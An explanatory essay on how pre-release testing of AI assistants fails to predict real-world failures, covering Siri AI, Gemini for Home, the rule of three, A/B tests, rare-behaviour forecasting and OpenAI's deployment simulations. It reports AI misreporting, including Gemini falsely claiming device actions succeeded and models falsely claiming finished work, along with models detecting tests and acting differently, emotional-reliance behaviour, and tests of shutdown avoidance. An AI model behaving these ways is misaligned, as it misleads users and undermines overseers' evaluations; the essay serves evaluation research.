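Apple finally released Siri AI on September 14, 2026, with iOS 27, the latest version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple (2026) calls it "an entirely new version of Siri", so we can't judge from its quality how the 2025 features would have turned out with a little more work. The release was cautious. iOS 27 had about three months of beta testing, and Siri AI kept its beta label and worked only in English at first. MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) adds that users had to join a waitlist and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, although iOS 27 runs on models as old as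 the iPhone 11.

#### One reviewer's 125 requests

The technology writer David Pogue used the Siri AI beta all summer and then put 125 requests to the released version. In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) calls it "so much better than you think". Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) reports some surprising successes and "a few failures", which pointed especially to the need to connect with more apps, such as Health.

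Pogue's planned set of 125 requests is better evidence than a handful of anecdotes. But he chose the requests himself after months of learning what Siri could do, so any success rate would apply to his selection and might not hold for people who ask for other things.

Pogue also published a log of one hectic day, which he picked to show Siri's potential. Siri gave him his flight time and hotel membership number, and it used old photos to identify the barbecue restaurant he had visited in Austin. It could not find a photo of him with Tim Cook. When he asked for the closest food of any kind, it sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked government building. A grader who checked that answer against a map would probably have marked it correct.

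#### Trouble with lists, lights and timers

Other users had trouble with simpler requests. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) collects complaints from Reddit. One shopper asked Siri for the remaining items on a grocery list and discovered at home that it had left some out. The shopper repeated the request several times and got the same incomplete answer. Others said that Siri failed to turn on lights.

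Several complaints concern speed. In *Siri is broken*, davep (2026) writes that setting timers and reminders on an Apple Watch used to be almost instant. With the new Siri, requests took about 20 seconds when they worked, but more often they failed. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) considers the new version capable but has to wait several seconds for it to pause audio.

These are regressions, and an offline evaluation could easily miss the slower responses. If it checks only whether the right timer exists at the end, an assistant that takes 20 seconds to set it still gets a full score.

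podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, recorded good and bad experiences together. Siri found a year-old email that confirmed a donation, in a second or two. But it took 5 to 10 seconds to pass on a command to open the garage door, and it sometimes refused to create a reminder until the user unlocked the phone. podfeet could find no pattern in the refusals. This was at the end of October, so the slowness was probably not just a problem of the first busy days.

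Testers disagreed about whether the new Siri was worse at basic tasks. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compared the old and new versions on everyday tasks for two weeks during beta testing. The new Siri could turn on one alarm, list the others set for around that time, and turn them on when the tester called them only "those". The reviewer considered it clearly better than the old version, though unfinished.

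The praise and the complaints can both be accurate because they are largely about different requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old Siri handled 99% of requests for timers and lights but only 21% of questions about a user's email and photos, while the new one handles 93% and 87%. The score on a test with equal numbers of each would rise from 60% to 90%, but someone who uses Siri only for timers and lights would see seven times as many failures.

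In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) describes having long used Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages, and having learned not to rely on it for much else. Many long-standing users may be in the same position. They will judge a new assistant first on the few things the old one did well.

### Gemini for Home

Google began moving households from Assistant to Gemini for Home in autumn 2025. Much of the trouble since then has involved basic commands. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) lists turning off the bedroom lights and setting a timer among the tasks that became "recurring headaches".

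The most misleading failure affected Gemini on watches. In September 2026, dozens of people reported on Reddit that they had used Gemini on their watch to control a light, an air conditioner or another device. According to *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026), nothing happened, but Gemini still responded that it had carried out the action. Advani calls this fault false success. A person standing next to the lamp notices at once, but someone who tries to turn off the air conditioning on the way to work may not find out until the evening that it is still running.

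Gemini apparently didn't have this problem on phones or smart speakers, so a test on a speaker would have missed the fault. A test on a watch would also have missed it if the tester checked only Gemini's reply. The tester has to send the command from each type of device and then check whether the lamp is on. A program could do this every night with a few real lamps.

The reports began around the time Google expanded the range of voice commands Gemini for Home accepts. If that update caused the fault, it was a regression, and people whose watches had worked the day before had no reason to expect it. But the timing alone does not prove that the update was the cause.

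Google released several rounds of repairs in the autumn. The late October repairs dealt with confused voice commands and silent alarms, among other things. In November, Google promised better handling of complex commands and fewer unhelpful refusals, and it made timers and alarms respond faster. Gemini can also now ask which device a user means when several match the request. The same update fixed rare cases in which Gemini had not set a sleep timer, which stops media after a chosen time. Few users would have noticed this failure as it happened, because they were probably asleep.

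Google's internal test results for Gemini for Home are not publicly known. The repairs show that Google knew about these faults by the autumn of 2026, but not what it knew at release. Speed is easy to measure, so Google probably knew how long a timer took. Outsiders can't tell whether it also knew about the silent alarms, so they can't assign the failures to a route with any confidence.

User reports can't supply the missing information, because they don't give a failure rate. For example, 60 complaints about the watches would mean that the fault affected 6,000 people if one affected user in a hundred posts a complaint, or 600,000 if one in ten thousand does. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people control their homes from a watch and how often.

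The same caution applies to positive reports. In *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, Steele (2026) saw signs by late November that opinion was shifting, based on a Reddit thread and a colleague who found that timers and light controls suddenly felt "snappy". One person in the thread, who had switched a year earlier, said an update that dealt with delays had taken the devices "from unusable to usable". Others still complained about inconsistencies and mistakes. The praise was mainly for speed, so it is weak evidence that Gemini now carries out more commands correctly.

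### What a beta label changes

A beta label warns users to expect failures, but it does not make the product fail less often. If users can decline the product, the label also affects who experiences the failures and how much harm results.

Siri AI is a fairly good example of an optional beta. People have to turn it on, and Stinson explains that they can return to the old assistant, now called Siri Classic, in the settings. A user who mainly wants quick timers can switch back the same day but loses the new features. Apple therefore has a reasonable case for releasing an assistant that is better at many things and worse at some.

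If many people try Siri AI and then switch back, Apple has evidence that something is wrong, even if they never file a complaint. But satisfaction among those who stay will look too high, because the people it served worst have left. People who join a beta waitlist are probably also more patient than the average iPhone owner.

The Post's podcasts were also optional, and anyone who distrusted them could read the articles instead. But a listener who had been warned only that AI can make errors, and not told that most scripts had failed the paper's own tests, could not have made an informed choice. A better warning would not have helped anyone the podcasts misquoted, since that person had never agreed to take part in a beta.

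When a company withdraws the old product, a beta label can only warn users about the new one. Google plans to retire Assistant on August 2, 2027. Going back to Assistant from Gemini already takes some effort. The person who started the Reddit thread had planned to set up a new home in Google's system in case Gemini turned out badly. After the retirement, people who need a speaker that reliably turns on the lights will have to put up with Gemini's failures or buy another company's product. For someone who can't easily reach a light switch, losing that reliability is much more serious than losing an optional podcast.

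Google will also lose evidence about Gemini's quality when it removes Assistant. While people can choose between the two, Google can learn from how many stay with Assistant or return to it. Once Assistant is gone, people may keep using Gemini only because they have already paid for the speakers.

Even now, Gemini may look better in the comparison than it should, because Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, making it easier to beat. Some users suspect that Google deliberately made Assistant worse to get them to switch. Steele reports that Google presented the first removals as a way to focus on quality and reliability, but describes the second set as aimed squarely at moving devices to Gemini. A fairer test would measure how reliably and quickly Gemini does each task that Assistant could do before the removals.

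## How well tests before release predict failures after it

A company about to launch a product must use test results from perhaps a few thousand requests to predict what will happen over many millions. Even if the product passes every test, it could have failures too rare to show up in a sample that small but frequent enough to occur many times after release. Finding test requests that resemble what people will actually ask is a harder problem. OpenAI has tried to solve it by having unreleased models answer real past conversations, with mixed but fairly encouraging results.

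### What a clean test can rule out

A chatbot can answer 1,000 ordinary test requests without a mistake and still have a failure rate above zero. One that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass such a test about 90% of the time.

If a test finds no failures, we can work out how high the failure rate could be before that result became very surprising. If the failure rate is p, the chance that one answer is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, so we set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

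If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The 1995 paper looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

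For the chatbot, 1,000 clean answers give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the chatbot then receives 100 million requests, that result is compatible with as many as 300,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, but 1,000 answers are too few to show it. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean answers. At one minute per answer, checking them would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

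Even these limits are too low if the grader misses failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles, to 0.6% in this example. The AI graders in Advani's study, for example, were poor at spotting false reports of success.

The trials also have to be independent. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. For example, the 1,000 requests might consist of 20 questions, each worded 50 ways. If the chatbot tends to get all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the testers have effectively run about 20 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 14%.

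Testing a single wording is also unreliable. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt format shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. A good test needs many questions, in the wordings people actually use.

### Why an A/B test can miss a rare fault

An A/B test covers far more requests than people could grade by hand, but the company often compares only totals, such as the number of complaints.

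Suppose the new version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 of 100,000 test conversations, while the old version gives none in the same number. Suppose also that 1% of conversations with either version lead to a complaint about something routine, such as a slow reply. Each version then draws about 1,000 routine complaints. Even if all 10 people who received dangerous advice complain, the company sees roughly 1,010 complaints about the new version and 1,000 about the old one.

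Chance alone typically moves a count of 1,000 complaints by about 32, its square root, and the difference between two such counts by about 45. The company would need around 90 extra complaints, rather than ten, before it had good reason to think that the new version was worse.

A larger test makes the extra complaints easier to detect, but only slowly. Each group would need about 8 million conversations for them to stand out. A company with as many users as OpenAI could run a test that large, but by the end the new version would have given dangerous advice about 800 times.

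Counting the fault itself works much better. If a program checks every conversation for dangerous advice and finds 10 cases with the new version and none with the old, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which would put all 10 in the new version's group only about once in 1,000 tries. But someone must first think to look for dangerous advice. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations with the new version has only about a 10% chance of finding a case.

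A/B tests are good at detecting small changes in common things, such as waiting times, but bad at detecting rare faults through general measures of satisfaction. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update had a different problem, which was that users seemed to like the faulty behaviour.

### The mix of requests

The rule of three applies only to the kind of request that the testers sampled. If they find no failures in a thousand answers about history, they still learn very little about how often the product will fail on questions about medicine doses.

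Long before chatbots, software engineers approached this problem with an operational profile, a complete list of the things people do with a program and the probability of each. In slides on software reliability, Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a telephone system. Answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of its work, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. If testers choose their trials in the same proportions, the failure rate they measure should be close to the one users will experience.

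The proportions matter because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each show up on average once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that shows up every five years. The number of faults found in testing is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate.

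Rare faults are harder to dismiss in a consumer product. If a million people each use a program continuously, a fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of use will affect about 200 of them every year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the fault does.

The same model can seem more or less accurate depending on the mix of questions it gets. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the easier set, the user can expect about 84% of answers to be correct. If only 20% do, the figure is about 62%. The researchers had no data on real use, so they invented the mixes they compared.

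A company may have few records of what users ask when a product is new or a group of users is small. For these cases, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes testing each kind of request separately and combining the results using a range of plausible mixes of requests. This gives an interval for the failure rate, which narrows as the company collects more records.

Deliberately difficult prompts can also help estimate the failure rate after release if the company knows how common such prompts are in real use. Suppose questions about doses make up 1% of requests but half of a 1,000-prompt test, and the product gets 10 of the 500 dose questions wrong and everything else right. The failure rate on the test is 1%, but the correct estimate for real use is 2% of 1%, or 0.02%.

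Zhao argues that a claim about reliability should name the users, the task and the version of the product. His made-up example is a customer-service assistant that handles billing disputes. The company accepts the assistant only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong billing advice or a false report that the dispute is resolved. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, if they were a random sample of real disputes and the graders missed no failures. This test is practical for a narrow product, but a general chatbot has so many uses that a single figure could hide a high failure rate in one of them.

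The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results before release and behaviour in the real world, and gives three causes. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Good scores also don't reliably carry over to real use, and no set of tests can anticipate every way a product might fail.

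Models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A company that changed its chatbot's tone and then checked only its usual benchmarks could easily miss such an increase in errors.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in a test

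A test with 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such faults from near misses.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on a model usually choosing its words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer might get a harmful one once in 1,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimated it either by generating many answers to the same prompt or by calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful answer.

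Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a larger one, so the largest probability is likely to be higher in a bigger set of prompts. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow in a regular way as prompts are added, so they could extend the pattern beyond the prompts they had tested.

Suppose that the riskiest prompt in every 100 has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, it will be 2.25 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 0.6%, and about 1.7 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of about 2%. In practice, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which makes the pattern a straight line. They fit the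 line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The same approach can predict whether any harmful answer will appear. Small risks add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with results from a much larger part. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they encourage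 a company to launch.

If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, a prediction of 100 harmful answers could mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Such a forecast would still help a company tell whether a fault needs attention before launch or will probably never occur.

Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment without malicious users. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then used multiple-choice questions to see whether the assistant would choose to gain power or avoid a shutdown. Their forecasts were again better than the simpler method's. The researchers acknowledge, however, that choosing between two written options is quite unlike helping a customer.

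The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old, and mainly concerned misuse. The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so the experiments did not cover changes in users' requests after launch. Each forecast also depends heavily on ten prompts, and an unlucky selection can make it inaccurate.

The method may also suit some everyday failures better than others. An invented quotation could appear in one of 50 answers to the same request, so repeating the request would reveal the risk. But a search product that misreads one web page may give the same wrong answer to one question every time and never make a similar mistake on other questions. Google's advice to put glue on pizza may have been such a fault, and a thousand other cooking questions might have produced no near misses from which to forecast it. Jones and colleagues did not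 test either kind of failure.

### Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

The most direct way to test a realistic mix of requests is to reuse real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
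2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Settle the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason at length before answering. The sample came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

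They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using an AI model as the grader. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment, help with self-harm and encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly involve deception, such as inventing a search result or falsely claiming to have finished work.

#### Predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. The test consists of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They exist for only nine of the content categories.

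When the rate of a problem changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%), little better than chance.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they showed no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. That is fair, because a test that every version passes can't help a company choose between them. But without extremism, the scores would be 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. When smaller changes are included as well, they are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation is probably better, but the figures of 92% and 54% make its advantage look larger and more certain than it is.

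#### Predicting the rate itself

Predicting how often a failure will occur is more useful than predicting whether it will become more or less common, since even a problem that has doubled may be negligible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

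Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict the new model's rates of misbehavior better than simply assuming they would match the old model's. The results did not support this hypothesis. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

The simple forecast of no change was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the simulation introduced errors. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. A company can't choose the better method for each category, because it doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. But before launch a company mainly needs warning of new problems, which a forecast of no change can't provide.

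The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 was released. These did not beat either the simple forecast or the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. These clearly beat the challenging prompts. The team then found an error in how it had calculated the challenging-prompt forecasts, and fixing it left the advantage barely significant. The team says this final comparison should not count as confirmation of its hypothesis.

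#### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better estimate.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own past conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the real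 product, and they say they have since dealt with this.

That is encouraging for OpenAI, because it can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But as with other tests, the simulation has to match the released product. It would reveal a bug like the one that erased Claude Code's old reasoning only if it ran the same code around the model and left the session idle for an hour.

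Of the 20 categories, the closest to sycophancy were encouragement of delusions and "emotional reliance", in which the model encourages a harmful dependence on itself. Cases of emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. The simulation had predicted a slight fall, to 10.6.

One possible reason is that the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, after the old model's earlier replies, so a harmful relationship that develops over many replies may not have time to appear. But the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, so this may not be the explanation.

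#### Finding problems that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI had no category for it. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1, and the audit identified the behaviour. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, but it is only one example, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least 10 times. If so, it would probably have found any new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would give a much lower limit for a sample of this size, but it assumes that the grader would detect even a single case.

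OpenAI says its deployment simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a fault at that limit would have occurred 13,000 times a day. OpenAI therefore presents the simulations as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests, which can look for rare but serious failures directly.

#### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

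Models can often recognize a test, and may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

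Simulated conversations looked almost exactly like real ones to the model, which labelled about 5% of each as tests. The researchers also counted how often its written reasoning considered how someone might oversee or grade its work. The rate was 0.12% in real conversations, close to that in simulated ones, and ranged from 0.84% to 76% in traditional tests, depending on the type of test.

Models' ability to detect when they are being tested is a growing problem for traditional tests. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that its output often mentioned being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

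It is less clear how much everyday failures depend on whether a request looks like a test. A model that gets a date wrong will probably do so either way. But if a model checks its work more carefully when a request looks like a test, an offline evaluation will make it seem more reliable than users will find it.

#### Products that take actions

Replaying a conversation is harder when the product can act for its user, because a company can't let an unreleased model send real emails or delete real files in a test. Williams and colleagues tried using another model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The simulating model had access to the tools' original responses, a copy of the code from that time, examples of other tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

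The researchers then showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Code is a favourable case, though, because OpenAI could restore an exact copy of what the original model had worked on. An airline or a smart-home company would need a similarly faithful copy of its bookings or devices.

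OpenAI has continued to use the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model respond to recent conversations from GPT-5.4's users to estimate rates of disallowed content. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for that model. OpenAI's launch overview for GPT-6 Astra still reports results from challenging requests and red teaming.

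New uses are still hard to predict from old conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access while it developed new tests and safeguards.

#### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. The team had each of three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these chats.

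The forecasts were less accurate but still useful. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

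An outsider could use WildChat to compare products from different companies on the same requests. But WildChat's conversations took place on ChatGPT, and the researchers checked their forecasts only against ChatGPT, so the results may be less accurate for products with different users.

### Ordinary factual errors are still untested

Williams and colleagues did not show that a company can forecast ordinary factual errors. Their "fabricated facts" category covers only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not. It excludes honest mistakes, such as giving the wrong year for a treaty or misreading a shop's opening hours.

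Some of the other categories overlap with everyday failures. The simulation predicted 281 false claims of completed work per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 259. False statements about tools rose from 65 to 207, close to the predicted 198. The simulation underestimated fabricated facts, predicting 127 when the actual rate was 322.

OpenAI says the method could be applied to any property of a model's behaviour. Factual errors are relatively common, so sampling should not be the main obstacle to measuring them. OpenAI found major errors in 4.8% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 480 with a major error, enough to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of its value. Newer models make fewer errors, so they would need larger samples.

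Factual errors are likely to be much harder to grade than deception. A grader can look for deception by comparing a model's answer with its reasoning, but to find factual errors it has to know the truth or find it in a reliable source. The truth may also have changed by the time a conversation is replayed. If someone asked in November whether a museum was open that day, and the conversation is replayed in December, both the model and the grader need the museum's November calendar.

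## Experiments on ordinary requests and ordinary users

Replaying old conversations can show that a new model will fail more often, but not why a model with excellent test scores gets a simple request wrong. Controlled experiments are better for finding the causes, because researchers change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a question. Researchers have found that some questions are easy for people but hard for models, that a small change in wording can change the answer, and that models do worse when a request arrives over several messages. They have also found that people may leave out something the chatbot needs to know, or fail to act on good advice.

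### Questions that are easy for people

We usually assume that someone who can do hard sums can also do easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for language models. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and reworking information, such as extracting the domain from an email address. They wrote each kind of task in 15 natural phrasings. They also surveyed people to estimate how often an average person would expect to fail each question.

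The models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, but they still made mistakes on even the easiest ones. The main exception was GPT-4 on easier science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions. A good score can hide simple failures in this way. If a new version gets 30 more hard questions right and no more easy ones, its total rises, but someone who asks only easy questions sees no benefit.

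When early models failed, they often gave no usable answer, whereas later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. In a second survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They did well only on tasks that were easy to check, such as anagrams and simple sums.

The percentages in this experiment are now out of date. Many current products reason at length or use tools such as calculators, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that do this. But later experiments show that newer models still have surprising gaps.

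#### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model once, and only 11 chose driving. When he asked each model ten more times, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

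A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time will usually pass if asked once, but it has only a 3% chance of passing ten times in a row. A model can also pass a single run with bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar model passed at first by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food takes energy. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

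The question is a little harder than it looks. Of 10,000 people who answered it, 71.5% chose driving, so seven of the models did better than the people surveyed.

The question soon became famous, so a later model may answer it correctly only because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions like this. To deal with this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions in *The Model Says Walk* in pairs. In the second question of one pair, the person is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card and should walk, so a model that always recommends driving gets only the first question right.

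Their main test has 100 such pairs about everyday choices. The two versions of a question differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp". For each version, at least four of five human raters had to agree on the better choice. The researchers asked each of ten models every question seven times, using the model versions available in July 2026.

The five strongest models missed a hidden requirement in at most 4% of tries. But all ten models acted on requirements that did not apply in 12% to 39% of tries, compared with 10% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the questions with a hidden requirement but fell to fourth place when the scoring counted both halves of each pair.

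The models therefore handled most types of hidden requirement well, but they still had trouble with the car wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination. On average they chose correctly 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% or more on the other types. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time.

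#### Pictures and counting

The gaps are wider for images. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) compared people with 18 models on simple prompts. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found easier tended to be harder for the models (correlation −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas, though people found both very easy. The prompt writers were trying to make models fail, so this pattern may not hold for typical requests.

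*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and AI models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. A model that is excellent at mathematics may therefore give a wrong answer when a user photographs a shelf and asks how many jars are on it.

To find such gaps before launch, a company can have members of the public write and answer simple questions, some with photographs, and keep the questions that nearly everyone gets right. It should then ask the product each question about ten times. If the product could get a question right out of habit, the company should pair it with a similar question where the same habit would give a wrong answer.

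The wording of grading instructions can also cause errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers with instructions that mentioned the hidden requirement. On questions where the requirement did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes.

### Small changes in wording

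Most tests use only one wording of each request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave a model credit for a request only if it handled ten nearly identical versions correctly. On instructions about the number of words in a reply, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the ordinary test and 88.0% on this stricter one. The score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

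So for at least 8% of the requests, GPT-5 passed the ordinary test but failed some version that a user could just as well have typed. If it had an independent 4% chance of failing each version, it would have handled all ten versions correctly for only about 66% of requests. It did so for 88%, so its failures must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. A company can look for those requests and try to fix them.

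Wording can also affect which version of a model looks best. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the resulting model rankings with the originals. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order had not changed, was 0.82 with typing errors, between 0.80 and 0.89 with various paraphrases, and only 0.63 with changed line breaks. If two candidates for release have similar scores, the test's formatting could determine which one the company launches.

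Sensitivity to wording has fallen as models have improved. Zhou and colleagues found that chat models were steadier across the 15 phrasings than the raw models they came from, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Leading models probably no longer have swings as large as the one Zhao cites for an older model, but the results for GPT-5 show that the problem remains.

#### Details that users leave out

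People rarely mention what seems obvious to them. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues added a clause to their questions stating the hidden requirement, for example that a couch was far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an equally long but irrelevant clause about the couch's grey cover. Stating the requirement raised the share of correct choices by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 11 or 12 for two other open models, and at most 7 for the rest. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference. Weaker models therefore depend more on users to state such requirements.

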